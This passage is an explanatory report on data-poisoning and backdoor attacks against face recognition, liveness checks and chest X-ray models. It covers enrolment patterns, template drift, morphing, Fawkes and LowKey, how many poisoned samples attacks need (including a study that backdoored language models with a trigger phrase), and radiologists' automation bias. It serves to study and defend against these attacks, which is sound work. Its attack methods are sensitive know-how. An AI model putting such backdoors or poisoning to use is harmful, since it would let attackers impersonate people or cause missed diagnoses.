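The success rates for single models are all above 90%, but they do not predict which attacks survive a full pipeline. The backdoor that misplaces the eyes and mouth had a survival rate of at least 81.7% in every pipeline that used AENet as the liveness check and at most 1.6% in every pipeline that used the other one. Le Roux and colleagues conclude that one backdoored model is enough to compromise a whole system. Their results support this for many combinations of models, but a developer can't tell from the poisoned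 model alone whether a particular system is at risk.

A poisoned liveness check also allows an attack that needs no accomplice. An attacker could hold up a printed photograph of a real customer with the trigger on it. If the liveness check accepts the photograph, an unpoisoned extractor may correctly match it to the customer. The survival rate excludes this case because it counts only matches between different people. The small patch had a survival rate of 1.2%, but the poisoned check accepted 43.3% of the spoof faces that carried it. A small trigger could suit this attack better than a large one because it leaves more of the customer's face visible.

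Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, attacked liveness checks by hiding some features of one chosen spoof image in photographs of live faces, with almost no visible change. The photographs kept their correct label, "live", and a model trained on them could learn to accept the chosen spoof as live too.

The attack reached a 100% success rate against two liveness models on SiW, a set of videos of 165 people. On OULU-NPU, which has 55 people, the best result was 43.3%. To get these results, the attacker had to replace 50% to 80% of the live training images. Anyone who can do that practically controls the dataset, so the attack is more plausible for a data supplier than for an outsider. Le Roux and colleagues changed labels as well as images, and reached at least 99.9% on single liveness models with a poisoning rate of 10%.

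Iwamatsu and colleagues argue that their attack would be hard to notice because it hardly changes accuracy. Accuracy did change little in one of the two cases where the attack had a 100% success rate, with the average error on ordinary tests falling from 2.6% to 2.0%. In the other case, the error rose from 12.7% to 19.1%, which a developer with an earlier version to compare against would probably notice.

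### The accomplice and the "master face"

The main attack on the extractor works only if an accomplice enrols with the trigger. Several people can then share that one enrolled identity. The attack does not give them access to the account of a customer who enrolled normally, because that customer's embedding lies outside the region where the extractor puts triggered faces. Staff who supervise enrolment may also see the trigger and ask the person to remove it.

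An attacker with an accomplice may not need poisoned data. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) showed that a person can enrol while wearing a mask designed to confuse an unpoisoned extractor. In the main pipeline, a version of this mask had a survival rate of 23.6%, slightly higher than that of the small patch that relied on a poisoned extractor.

A "master face" attack, in which a single triggered face matches many people who enrolled normally, would be far more dangerous because it needs no accomplice. Le Roux and colleagues tried to produce one by adding a trigger to random photographs and shuffling the names, and also by changing the training loss to pull triggered and ordinary embeddings together. On isolated extractors, the highest success rate was 15.2% on one of the five architectures and at most 6.3% on the other four.

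Geometry helps explain the failure. If the embeddings of k enrolled people are all at right angles to one another, a single embedding can have a cosine similarity of at most 1/√k with all of them at once. At a threshold of 0.5, it can therefore match at most four people. Real embeddings are not exactly at right angles, and some people look alike, so a master face could match a few more. But if the extractor separates people well, no single embedding is close to most of them.

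The attempts still left a usable backdoor. In the versions with shuffled names, two triggered faces matched each other in at least 95.5% of comparisons, although neither matched many ordinary faces. An attacker who failed to create a master face could therefore use an accomplice instead.

### A sticky note in front of a camera

Most of these tests added the trigger to image files. Le Roux and colleagues also tried a real object, a beige sticky note held beside the face. They photographed the note from different angles and pasted the pictures into training images to poison a MobileFaceNet extractor. The attack worked 100% of the time on image files.

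They then photographed 10 people with the note in nine sessions over two days and ran the photographs through a complete pipeline. The survival rate was about 70% when both photographs in a pair came from the same day and about 20% when they came from different days. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting. Covering part of the note with a hand or drawing on it could also stop it from working.

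The lower figure is closer to how the attack would work in practice, because people usually enrol well before they use a system. It is a rough estimate, since it comes from only 10 people and two days. An attacker could also try more than once, but another attempt in the same light might fail for the same reason.

The backdoor that makes a detector report a false face did better. The researchers printed its trigger on white paper, and when both people used the same printout, the survival rate was above 95%. The system was therefore comparing two pictures of the same sheet of paper, and staff watching the camera would have seen someone holding it up.

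## Altered photographs in the database a face is compared with

A face recognition model without a backdoor can still misidentify people if someone has altered its reference photographs, because the matcher then compares new faces with misleading embeddings. Researchers often call this poisoning too, although the training data stay clean. The damage is limited to the altered entries, but changing one entry usually takes far less access than changing a training set.

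### A pattern worn at enrolment

An insider, such as a student at a university with face-controlled doors, can enrol while wearing a printed pattern over part of the face. Other people who wear the same pattern can then match the insider's entry. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* explains why this works without poisoned training data. Extractors distinguish people mainly by a small area of the face, especially the eyes and nose. When the researchers blanked out that area in photographs of different people, the embeddings moved closer together. A shared pattern there also gives the faces a strong feature in common.

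The attacker needs a willing insider and the pattern, but no photographs of the people who will later wear it. The researchers fitted a pattern to one extractor and tested it on that extractor and five others. When they designed it with high-quality celebrity photographs, different people wearing it matched in 92 to 100% of comparisons. With lower-quality photographs, the rate on the other five extractors fell as low as 52%.

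They also tested five commercial services, first with image files and then with printed patterns that volunteers wore both at enrolment and at login.

| Service | Success with image files | Success with printed patterns |
|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100% | 24 of 25 |
| Face++ | 100% | 24 of 25 |
| Alibaba | 99.6% | 14 of 25 |
| Tencent | 42.7% | 8 of 25 |
| Huawei | 18.6% | 2 of 25 |

The attack was tested on three access devices with liveness checks. It worked in all 25 cases on the Hikvision device, 13 on the SenseTime and 5 on the MoreDian. (The paper gives the SenseTime result as 42%, but 13 of 25 is 52%.) Impostors had up to three tries. When they also wore an ordinary face mask, which these devices are meant to tolerate, the attack worked in all 25 cases on every device. The mask hid most of the remaining differences between impostor and insider. These results are rough estimates because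 the 25 cases came from only five insiders and five impostors.

A supervisor who insisted on an uncovered face at enrolment would stop the attack, but the users the researchers surveyed said they were rarely supervised. The paper also recommends liveness and pattern detection at enrolment, a second factor such as a PIN at login, and asking users to take off face masks. The researchers tested only one defence, retraining the extractor to separate faces that share a pattern. This reduced the similarity at first, but accuracy on ordinary faces then collapsed. Comparing the enrolment picture with an older, trusted photograph of the insider would probably work better, because the pattern hides the features that make the insider recognisable.

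### Stored faces that change over time

Many systems store several embeddings of each user, together called a template, and add new ones as the user ages, grows a beard or buys glasses. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic showed how an attacker could use these updates to move a user's template towards the attacker's face. The attacker needs repeated access to the camera and one photograph of the user. In each attempt, the attacker wears coloured glasses that make their face just similar enough to the user's for the system to accept and store it. Eventually the system accepts the attacker without glasses.

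How fast this works depends on how the system compares faces. Suppose it accepts any embedding within a distance R of the template's average, and the attacker always lands exactly on that boundary, in the direction of their own face. If the template began with n embeddings, k injections move the average by

R × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + k)]

If a system accepts faces within a distance R of the mean of 10 stored embeddings, three injected photographs can move that mean by 0.25R and ten can move it by 0.67R. If the system instead measures the distance to the nearest stored embedding, each injected photograph can extend the accepted region by R.

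In experiments, too, the attack needed fewer injections when the system compared a face with the nearest embedding instead of the average. Lovisotto and colleagues tried 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim, and counted an attack as successful once the system accepted more than half of the attacker's ordinary photographs. When a system using the FaceNet extractor compared faces with the average, the attack succeeded for 1% of pairs after one injection, 9% after three and 77% after ten. When it compared them with the nearest embedding, the figures were 40%, 93% and 95%. The system rejected the real owner hardly more often than before, so the owner would have no reason to enrol again.

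In these tests the attacker knew which extractor the system used. When the attacker had to prepare the glasses on a different one, the success rate after ten injections was about 15%, ranging from 5% to 30% depending on the combination of extractors. The researchers also added the glasses to photographs digitally. Real glasses would give the attacker less control over the embedding, and each rejected attempt could lock the device.

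Their detector compares the directions of successive updates. For each new embedding, it takes the difference between the template's average and that embedding, then computes the cosine similarity of consecutive differences. An attacker has to keep moving the template in the same direction, so the similarity stays high, whereas the owner's changes mostly point in different directions. The detector caught more than 99% of attacks by the second injection, when the system still accepted the attacker's bare face less than 6% of the time.

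The detector also rejects some genuine updates. At the threshold where it missed attacks and rejected genuine updates at the same rate, that rate was 5 to 8% over all updates and 11 to 15% when the owner had put on glasses or sunglasses, which shift the embedding in a consistent direction. A false alarm does little harm, since the system only discards an update. However, the researchers tested the detector on their own attack and not on one designed to evade it. A simpler check is to require a PIN or password before each update, as Windows Hello did at the time. An attacker who doesn't know the PIN or password then can't change the template.

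### One passport photograph for two people

A morph is a photograph that blends two faces so that it resembles both. An attacker can have an accomplice with a clean record apply for a passport with the morph. If the passport office does not notice, both can travel on the same genuine passport, as *Arc2Morph* (2026) explains. The attacker also needs photographs of both people and an office that lets applicants supply their own picture.

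The geometry of embeddings makes it easier for a morph to match two people than many. The earlier limit of 1/√k, which prevents one "master face" from matching many unrelated people, also applies here. It is 0.71 for two people whose embeddings are at right angles, well above a threshold of 0.5, but only 0.32 for ten. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* cites an attack that fits this pattern. It enrols one disguised face for several known impostors, and its success drops almost to zero when there are ten.

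Researchers have studied morphing since 2014, and the morphs have improved. Older programs line up landmarks such as the eyes and mouth and blend the pixels, while newer ones generate a face with a neural network. *Arc2Morph* compared several methods on real and synthetic photographs. Its own generated morphs fooled face recognition about as well as landmark morphs did, and sometimes better. Earlier generated morphs had been less effective than landmark morphs.

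Some detectors examine only the submitted photograph for traces of blending. *Printed and Scanned* (2026) describes these detectors as fragile once a photograph has been printed and scanned, probably because the process blurs the traces. This is a problem for offices that accept paper photographs.

Other detectors compare the document photograph with a trusted live picture. A good morph matches both people by design, so the detector has to find signs of a second face, not just check that the pictures match. *Face Re-morphing* (2026) distinguishes between the passport office, where the live picture shows the accomplice, and the border, where it shows the person using the accomplice's document. A detector may do well in one setting and badly in the other. The surest safeguard is to have an official take the photograph at the counter, so that the applicant has no picture to alter.

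### How Fawkes and LowKey were meant to work

Some people alter their own reference photographs to protect themselves from companies that collect portraits from the web and build search engines that can name a stranger. Fawkes, released in July 2020, and LowKey, released in January 2021, make small changes to a photograph before its owner posts it. People still recognise the face, but an extractor gives it a misleading embedding, which the company stores under the right name. When a security camera later takes an unaltered picture of the same person, the picture's embedding lies far from the stored one and the search should fail.

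Neither tool has access to the company's extractor, so both compute the changes on publicly available extractors and rely on the company's extractor making the same mistake. If the company trains a model on the altered photographs, this is a clean-label attack on its training data. If the company only stores the photographs for comparison, they corrupt the database but do not change the model.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested both tools on photographs of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 people in turn, they altered all of the person's "posted" photographs, then searched for that person with unaltered ones. The tools worked fairly well against an older extractor. The search failed for 55 to 77% of pictures, compared with 8% for people who had altered nothing.

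### The objection that the recogniser moves last

The user has to choose the alteration before posting the photograph, and can't change it once someone has made a copy. The company can choose its extractor years later and needs only one that resists the alteration, so the alteration has to work against every future extractor.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed two ways to find an extractor that the altered photographs don't fool. The first was to run the public tools on other people's photographs and train an extractor to give the altered and unaltered versions similar embeddings. After this training, people who used Fawkes or LowKey were no harder to recognise than anyone else. The second was to wait for a newer extractor. An updated Fawkes from April 2021 always fooled the extractor it was designed against, but failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey still worked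 against MagFace, but not against a face model that the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model released in the same month as LowKey.

Updating Fawkes does not protect photographs already altered with an earlier version. When half of a person's pictures were altered with the first version and half with the updated one, the search failed only 6% of the time, even with the extractor that the update was designed to fool. One stored photograph that does not mislead the extractor can be enough for a match. If each altered photograph had a 95% chance of misleading the extractor, independently of the rest, all 50 of a person's photographs would do so only about 8% of the time. A single unaltered picture also greatly weakened the protection in the experiments. Most people already have unaltered pictures online, and a company could use those from before 2020.

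The database's operator could also detect the altered photographs. A detector trained on photographs of 25 people identified altered photographs of 20 other people with 99.8% precision and 99.8% recall, meaning that almost every photograph it flagged was altered and it missed almost none of the altered ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fear that the alteration tools leave some users worse off, because people who trust them may post photographs they would otherwise have kept private. They recommend legislation instead.

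### Tests in 2025 and 2026

In *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (2025), Fan, Jiang and colleagues let the searcher add every newly recognised photograph to the database and search again, much as a phone updates its stored template of its owner's face. With one altered photograph as the starting point, this raised the share of the target's pictures that the search found from about 39% to 99% for Fawkes and from 9% to 99% for LowKey. The trial involved only one target.

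Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Invertible Threat*, used image restoration programs to undo the alterations. Afterwards, Fawkes prevented recognition in only 10 to 23% of cases, and a newer tool, Chameleon, in 22 to 70%. If the embeddings of altered photographs leak, they can also identify people. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) rebuilt faces from the embeddings of photographs altered with Fawkes, and a small recognition model still often matched the rebuilt faces to the original person.

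Many newer tools instead assume that the searcher already has a clear picture of someone, and they alter the photographs that the searcher is trying to find. Reported success is often above 90%, but Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, found that most published tests leave out the alignment step that real systems use. When they added that step for photographs altered with a standard method, the share that escaped recognition fell from 54.8% to 24.4% on four older extractors, and from 40.9% to 1.9% on three modern ones. On the commercial service Face++, the method protected 13% of photographs, compared with 72% in the usual laboratory test.

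Three of these studies also provide the best evidence for protective alteration, because each found a way to recover much of the lost protection. When Parlayıcı and colleagues accounted for alignment while computing the changes, the standard method protected 47.3% of photographs from the modern extractors, and their own stronger method protected 83.9%. LowKey had already accounted for alignment in 2021, but later designers dropped the idea. Fan and colleagues attributed the success of repeated searching to alterations that resemble one another, and raised protection by more than 40% by varying them.

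In 2021, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggested that secret randomness for each user might stop companies from training against a public tool, but they called the design of that randomness an open problem. Zhang and colleagues later gave each user a secret key that changes how their tool alters photographs, and trained the tool against a restoration program. The tool still prevented recognition in 86 to 93% of cases after the restoration attacks.

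Careful alteration can therefore hide many photographs from today's recognisers, which may help someone whose pursuer is searching now. The tests are much weaker evidence of lasting privacy, because they all used extractors that already existed. A secret key doesn't protect a photograph from a better extractor run on it five years later. Even when the software's first answer is wrong, the person may still be identified, since police may look through a list of 50 candidates.

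## How many poisoned images an attack needs, and whether one has happened

Researchers have planted backdoors with as few as a few dozen poisoned images and as many as hundreds of thousands. Abtahi and colleagues argue that an attacker needs only 100 to 500, however large the training set is. If they are right, pooling a million X-rays would not protect a hospital. The evidence for their claim is much stronger for language models than for image models.

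### Where the figure of 100 to 500 comes from

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care AI system, typically with an attack success rate of at least 60%. They found that success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data. They estimate, from expert judgement rather than measurements, that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to notice the poisoning, and sometimes years.

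For convolutional networks, the type most X-ray studies use, their table gives 100 to 500 poisoned images in training sets of 10,000 to 1 million. The only study it cites in that row is BadNets, a 2019 paper on backdoors in neural networks. For vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the table gives 200 to 400 images and cites a 2018 paper on trojan attacks. That paper can't have tested vision transformers, which researchers introduced in 2020. Neither paper is a medical imaging study.

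The text cites only BadNets for its central claim about images, that an attack needs about 200 to 400 poisoned images whether the network is trained on 10,000 images or 1 million. A footnote refers to ten more papers in a supplement, which may support the claim better.

### The evidence from language models

The best support for the idea that an attack needs a roughly constant number of poisoned samples, however large the training set, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. The largest model learned this even though it was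 trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

Larger models also learn more from each example, which could make up for the extra clean text. To test this, the team also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Souly and colleagues note that they tested only a narrow set of backdoors.

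The simplified pneumonia model, in which a parameter b sets how strongly the trigger lowers the score, shows why the number can matter more than the share. The training program takes the images in batches of size B. After each batch it moves b by the learning rate η times the average slope. Only the m poisoned images contribute to that slope, each by its current score p. Over one pass through the data, b falls by about

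η × m × p / B

This formula does not include the size of the training set. Extra clean images make poisoned ones rarer in each batch, but they also add batches, and the two effects cancel out.

They cancel out only if the model remembers the trigger between poisoned images. Suppose training on each batch also shrinks b by a small fraction λ, because clean images partly overwrite what the model has learned. Then b settles where the two effects balance:

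|b| = η × β × p / λ

The outcome now depends on the poisoning rate β. Whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned images or a fixed share of the training set therefore depends on how quickly the network forgets, which only experiments can show.

### Experiments with images

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Carlini and Terzis attacked models that learn from captioned images. The number of poisoned images they needed was nearly constant over a wide range of training set sizes. With 300 poisoned images, the attack worked equally well in training sets of 50,000 and 3 million. With 75, it worked in sets of up to a million but weakened at 2 and 3 million.

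*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes a similar pattern for poisoned captions. The researchers enlarged the training set while keeping the poisoning rate fixed, so the number of poisoned captions grew. The attack's success rate rose quickly once there were enough of them, then levelled off. The share of poisoned captions alone can't explain the rise, because it didn't change.

Abtahi and colleagues also cite *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), which tested attacks that poisoned 1% of training sets of different sizes. Success varied with the size of the set, but without a consistent trend. This is a good reason not to compare attacks by percentage alone, but it doesn't show that a few hundred images are always enough. In the same study, two backdoor attacks that made only faint changes to the training images almost always failed with 500 poisoned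 images.

The table compares these attacks with two experiments from earlier sections. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Experiment | Training images | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamang, PneumoniaMNIST X-rays | 4,708 | About 47 | 1% | 98.9% |
| Tamang, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 500 | 1% | 91.7% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, CIFAR-10, faint changes | 50,000 | 500 | 1% | 1.0% and 2.7% |
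| Le Roux and colleagues, faces | 5.8 million | About 2,900 | 0.05% | 99.5–100% |
| Le Roux and colleagues, faces | 5.8 million | About 580 | 0.01% | 0.4–4.2% |

Tamang needed fewer than 100 poisoned images on the small X-ray set, so the lower end of the range is not a minimum. With an obvious trigger and a medical dataset of a few thousand images, an attacker may need fewer poisoned images than claimed.

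In the face experiment, by contrast, an attack failed with more than the supposed maximum of 500 poisoned images. Le Roux and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate in steps for one extractor, MobileFaceNet, using a small patch as the trigger and changing the labels. The attack still worked at a rate of 0.0005 but failed at 0.0001. Borsukiewicz and colleagues put the training set, MS1MV2, at 5.8 million images, so these rates correspond to about 2,900 and 580 poisoned images. Le Roux and colleagues tested no rate in between, so the minimum can't be narrowed further than that range. They also kept the training set the same size, so the number and share of poisoned images fell together, and the test can't show which of them mattered.

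Three of the attacks on faces and captioned images poisoned about 0.01% of the images. Chen, Liu and colleagues succeeded with 57 images among about 600,000, and Carlini and Terzis with 300 among 3 million, but the attack with 580 among 5.8 million failed. The failed attack used the most poisoned images and about the same share as the others, so something else must explain why it failed.

Vision transformers don't fit the claim well either. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines models trained on three standard image sets, each with at least 50,000 images. When 1% of the images were poisoned, or at least 500, some attacks succeeded only 40 to 70% of the time, and attacks at lower rates generally failed.

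None of these experiments kept the number of poisoned images fixed while enlarging a medical training set. Doing so would be the most direct test of whether the claim holds for hospitals.

### What else changes the number

An obvious trigger needs fewer poisoned images than a subtle one. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that larger patches worked much better than small ones. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that answer questions about pictures, image triggers that did poorly at a 1% poisoning rate all became reliable at about 5%.

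The developer's methods also affect whether an attack works. One of the attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested had an 86% success rate with 500 poisoned images in roughly its original setting. The rate fell to 1% when they halved the permitted change to each image, used more common networks, and trained with randomly flipped and cropped pictures, as most developers do.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned sample can be enough to backdoor some simple models. The result is theoretical and does not show that one altered X-ray would compromise a hospital's model.

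Le Roux and colleagues attribute the failure at their lowest poisoning rate, 0.0001, to the batch size of 1,024. Only about one batch in ten contained a poisoned face at that rate, so the extractor may have forgotten the trigger before the next poisoned face appeared. At 0.0005, about four batches in ten contained one. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the batch size. The language models learned their trigger even though nearly all of their batches must have contained no poisoned document.

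The learning rate could also have contributed. Le Roux and colleagues fine-tuned a clean extractor with a learning rate one tenth of that used in the original training. A lower learning rate weakens the effect of each poisoned image, according to the first formula above.

Abtahi and colleagues reason that a model trained for three to five passes through data containing 250 poisoned images processes poisoned images a total of 750 to 1,250 times. They consider this enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of the amount of clean data. The face attack failed even though its extractor was trained for 70 passes and processed poisoned faces about 40,000 times.

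An attack can need far fewer poisoned images when the developer fine-tunes an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a clean-label attack that uses no trigger and targets one particular image. When the developer trained only the last layer of a network that the attacker knew, 25 poisoned images among 2,500 succeeded in 85% of trials. The success rate was 8.5% when the attacker had to prepare the images on a different network. When the developer trained the whole network from scratch, 500 poisoned images succeeded in only 2.3% of trials. A hospital that adapts a well-known public model with a small local dataset may therefore be easier to attack than a company that trains its own model.

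Fine-tuning can also remove a backdoor. In *CleanCLIP* (2023), researchers poisoned 1,500 image-caption pairs in a model's pretraining data. After they fine-tuned the model on 5,000 or more clean, labelled images, the trigger almost never worked. However, the COVID-Net backdoors described earlier partly survived fine-tuning on 6,980 clean X-rays, so a hospital can't count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

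The number also depends on what the attacker wants. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied attacks that make a language model worse in general. They found that the damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoning rate. They also had to poison a larger share of the data than researchers who plant backdoors. A backdoor needs less poisoned data because its trigger rarely appears in clean data, so few clean examples counteract the poisoned ones.

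### Flipped labels need larger numbers

An attacker who flips labels has to outweigh the correct labels for similar patients. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the attacker must flip more than half of a group's pneumonia labels before the model reliably misses clear cases.

Suppose a group supplies 5% of the X-rays, and a fifth of that group's X-rays show pneumonia. In a set of 20,000 X-rays, the group has 200 pneumonia cases, and the attacker has to flip just over 100 of their labels. In a set of a million, the group has 10,000 cases, and the attacker has to flip just over 5,000.

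This casts doubt on the scenario in which an insider makes a pneumonia model miss disease in one demographic group. Abtahi and colleagues assume the attack would take only 250 to 300 poisoned images among a million X-rays. If the group were the one in the example, 300 flipped labels would lower the best score for a clear pneumonia only from about 1 to 0.97. The attack might work on a group with only a few hundred pneumonia cases. It might also work with a separate trigger, but then someone would have to get the trigger into each patient's scan.

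Random label flips also do little damage relative to their number. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, researchers trained simple models on 8,000 small pictures of digits or clothes. Changing 400 labels at random lowered accuracy by at most about 5 percentage points. When they used 400 pictures for a backdoor instead, the trigger worked at least 96.7% of the time.

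### Has anyone poisoned a system in use?

None of the studies described here documents a confirmed poisoning of a medical imaging or face recognition system in use. Abtahi and colleagues call their eight scenarios "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". They did not attack any working health care system, and the success rates they collected come from laboratory experiments. Their precedent for an attack through a supplier is SolarWinds, in which attackers tampered with software that thousands of organisations then installed. That attack did not involve training data, but it shows how far one compromised supplier can spread a problem.

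To confirm a poisoning attack, investigators would need evidence that someone deliberately changed training data and that the change affected a model in use. Ransomware, data theft, attempts to fool a face check and ordinary bias don't meet this standard. An altered scan doesn't either, unless someone deliberately put it into a training set and a model in use learned from it.

Schwarzschild and colleagues cite a survey in which 28 organisations feared data poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. The survey did not measure how often such attacks happen.

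How much a lack of confirmed cases shows depends on how likely it is that someone would discover an attack and make it public. If that chance is d for each attack, independently of the others, the probability that k attacks all stay hidden is

(1 − d)^k

If d is the chance that any one attack is discovered, ten attacks would all stay hidden about 60% of the time when d is 5%, and about 0.1% of the time when d is 50%.

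The value of d is unknown but probably low. A model with a backdoor can pass an ordinary accuracy test, and flipped labels can look like bias. Abtahi and colleagues say that regulators and those who validate clinical AI rarely require tests for deliberate manipulation. Few people have looked for attacks in the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues searched for replaced images and found none, but they checked only two general image collections for one type of attack.

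The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that no attack has happened, but successful attacks may in fact be rare. A criminal who breaks into a hospital's archive can demand a ransom straight away, but gains nothing from poisoning an image until someone trains a model on it and puts that model to use.

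## What a poisoned model could do to patients and to people misidentified

A poisoned model does harm when someone acts on its wrong answer. In a hospital, the harm depends on whether a doctor also looks at the X-ray, and how carefully. With face recognition, it depends on what a match allows and whether anyone checks it. No attack has been confirmed, so the best evidence comes from the errors of unpoisoned models and from experiments in which researchers showed doctors wrong answers.

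### Three ways to use software that reads X-rays

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,614 authorised AI devices in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). About 76% of them, or roughly 1,200, were for radiology. The list shows what companies may sell, not how many hospitals use each device or how much they rely on it.

A hospital can use a chest X-ray model as a second reader alongside a radiologist, to move urgent X-rays to the top of the worklist, or to report normal X-rays without a doctor. If the model is a second reader, the radiologist can still find a disease it missed. If it sorts the worklist, a radiologist still reads every X-ray, but a sick patient whose X-ray the model labels normal waits longer. If it reports normal X-rays by itself, nobody looks at that patient's X-ray unless something else raises a doubt.

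### Whether radiologists correct a wrong answer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked 10 readers from the British breast screening programme to read 60 mammograms, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the tool got wrong. For the 14 cancers the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also paused on slightly fewer places in these images when using it.

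False alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. On 14 healthy mammograms that the tool marked as suspicious, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. The low starting figure means these images looked suspicious to people too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the researchers' advice that vendors should above all reduce missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. An attacker who makes a model miss disease would exploit the error that these readers corrected least well. But the experiment was small, and every reader worked without the tool first, so the order of the sessions may have affected the results.

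Another experiment came closer to imitating a poisoned model because the researchers secretly changed the software's advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Filippo Pesapane and colleagues gave six breast radiologists 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category of suspicion. When the radiologists saw the advice before deciding, they followed the altered version in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they gave their own answer first, they still changed it to match the wrong advice in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The researchers suggest an unaided first reading as a safeguard, but it made little difference in their experiment.

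The two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2% when heatmaps highlighted the image areas behind the AI's answer. The radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last session, so practice may explain part of the improvement. A heatmap would probably help less when the AI misses a disease, because the software may have nothing to highlight.

Half of the mammograms in that experiment showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a product in use would be, so the figures don't show how often radiologists follow wrong advice in practice. Radiologists who rarely see an error may trust the software more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues built up such trust. They showed 27 radiologists ten mammograms with correct suggestions, followed by 40 of which 12 had wrong ones. Very experienced radiologists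 rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The AI was simulated, but a model with a backdoor could gain trust in a similar way, by giving correct answers until the trigger appears.

Some studies suggest that people reading medical images don't trust AI blindly. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision when a wrong first opinion came from AI instead of a person. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI on 86 occasions and were right on 76. That count excludes the occasions when most radiologists accepted a wrong answer, so it doesn't measure how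 often that happened.

The fracture study also shows how AI can weaken a second human check. Agreement between the radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they used the software, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. More agreement is good if they agree on the right answer, but two readers protect a patient best when they make different mistakes. If each of two radiologists independently finds 60% of the cases that the software missed, together they overlook 16% of those cases, compared with 40% if the software misleads both about the same patients.

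Ignoring the software would also make readers less accurate. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, the AI raised readers' AUC from 68.9% to 90.0%. It was wrong in only 12% of cases, though readers followed it in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and 76% of those where it raised a false alarm.

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested whether radiologists could spot altered mammograms. A neural network added or removed signs of cancer, and five radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images. The attack targeted a model that had already been trained. After a label-flipping attack, the patient's X-ray is unaltered, so the radiologist has to notice the disease.

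### A hypothetical count of missed patients

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 X-rays of patients from a group that an attacker has targeted, and 5% of them, or 500, show disease. Before the attack, the software has a false negative rate of 15% and misses 75 patients. Flipped labels raise the rate to 40%, and it misses 200. If radiologists recover a share r of those patients, the number still missed is

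500 × (false negative rate) × (1 − r)

| Share recovered by radiologists | Still missed before the attack | Still missed after the attack | Additional missed patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75 | 200 | 125 |
| 20% | 60 | 160 | 100 |
| 40% | 45 | 120 | 75 |
| 60% | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| 80% | 15 | 40 | 25 |

In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers found 39% of the cancers the tool had missed, close to the 40% row. In that row, radiologists would have to find 78% of the software's misses after the attack to bring the total back down to 45.

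The poisoned software could also be worse than no software. A radiologist working alone who missed 15% of the diseased patients would miss 75. With the poisoned software and a 40% recovery rate, the radiologist would miss 120, even if they accepted every case the software detected correctly.

The attack might do less damage than the table suggests, because some of the additional missed cases would be obvious to a radiologist. Ordinary software errors tend to involve faint or unusual signs of disease, whereas an attacker who flips labels at random also affects obvious cases. If radiologists caught 40% of the original 75 missed cases but 80% of the 125 added by the attack, they would overlook 70 patients instead of 120. None of these reader studies measured how often doctors catch obvious cases after a poisoned model has called them normal.

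### Longer waits on a worklist

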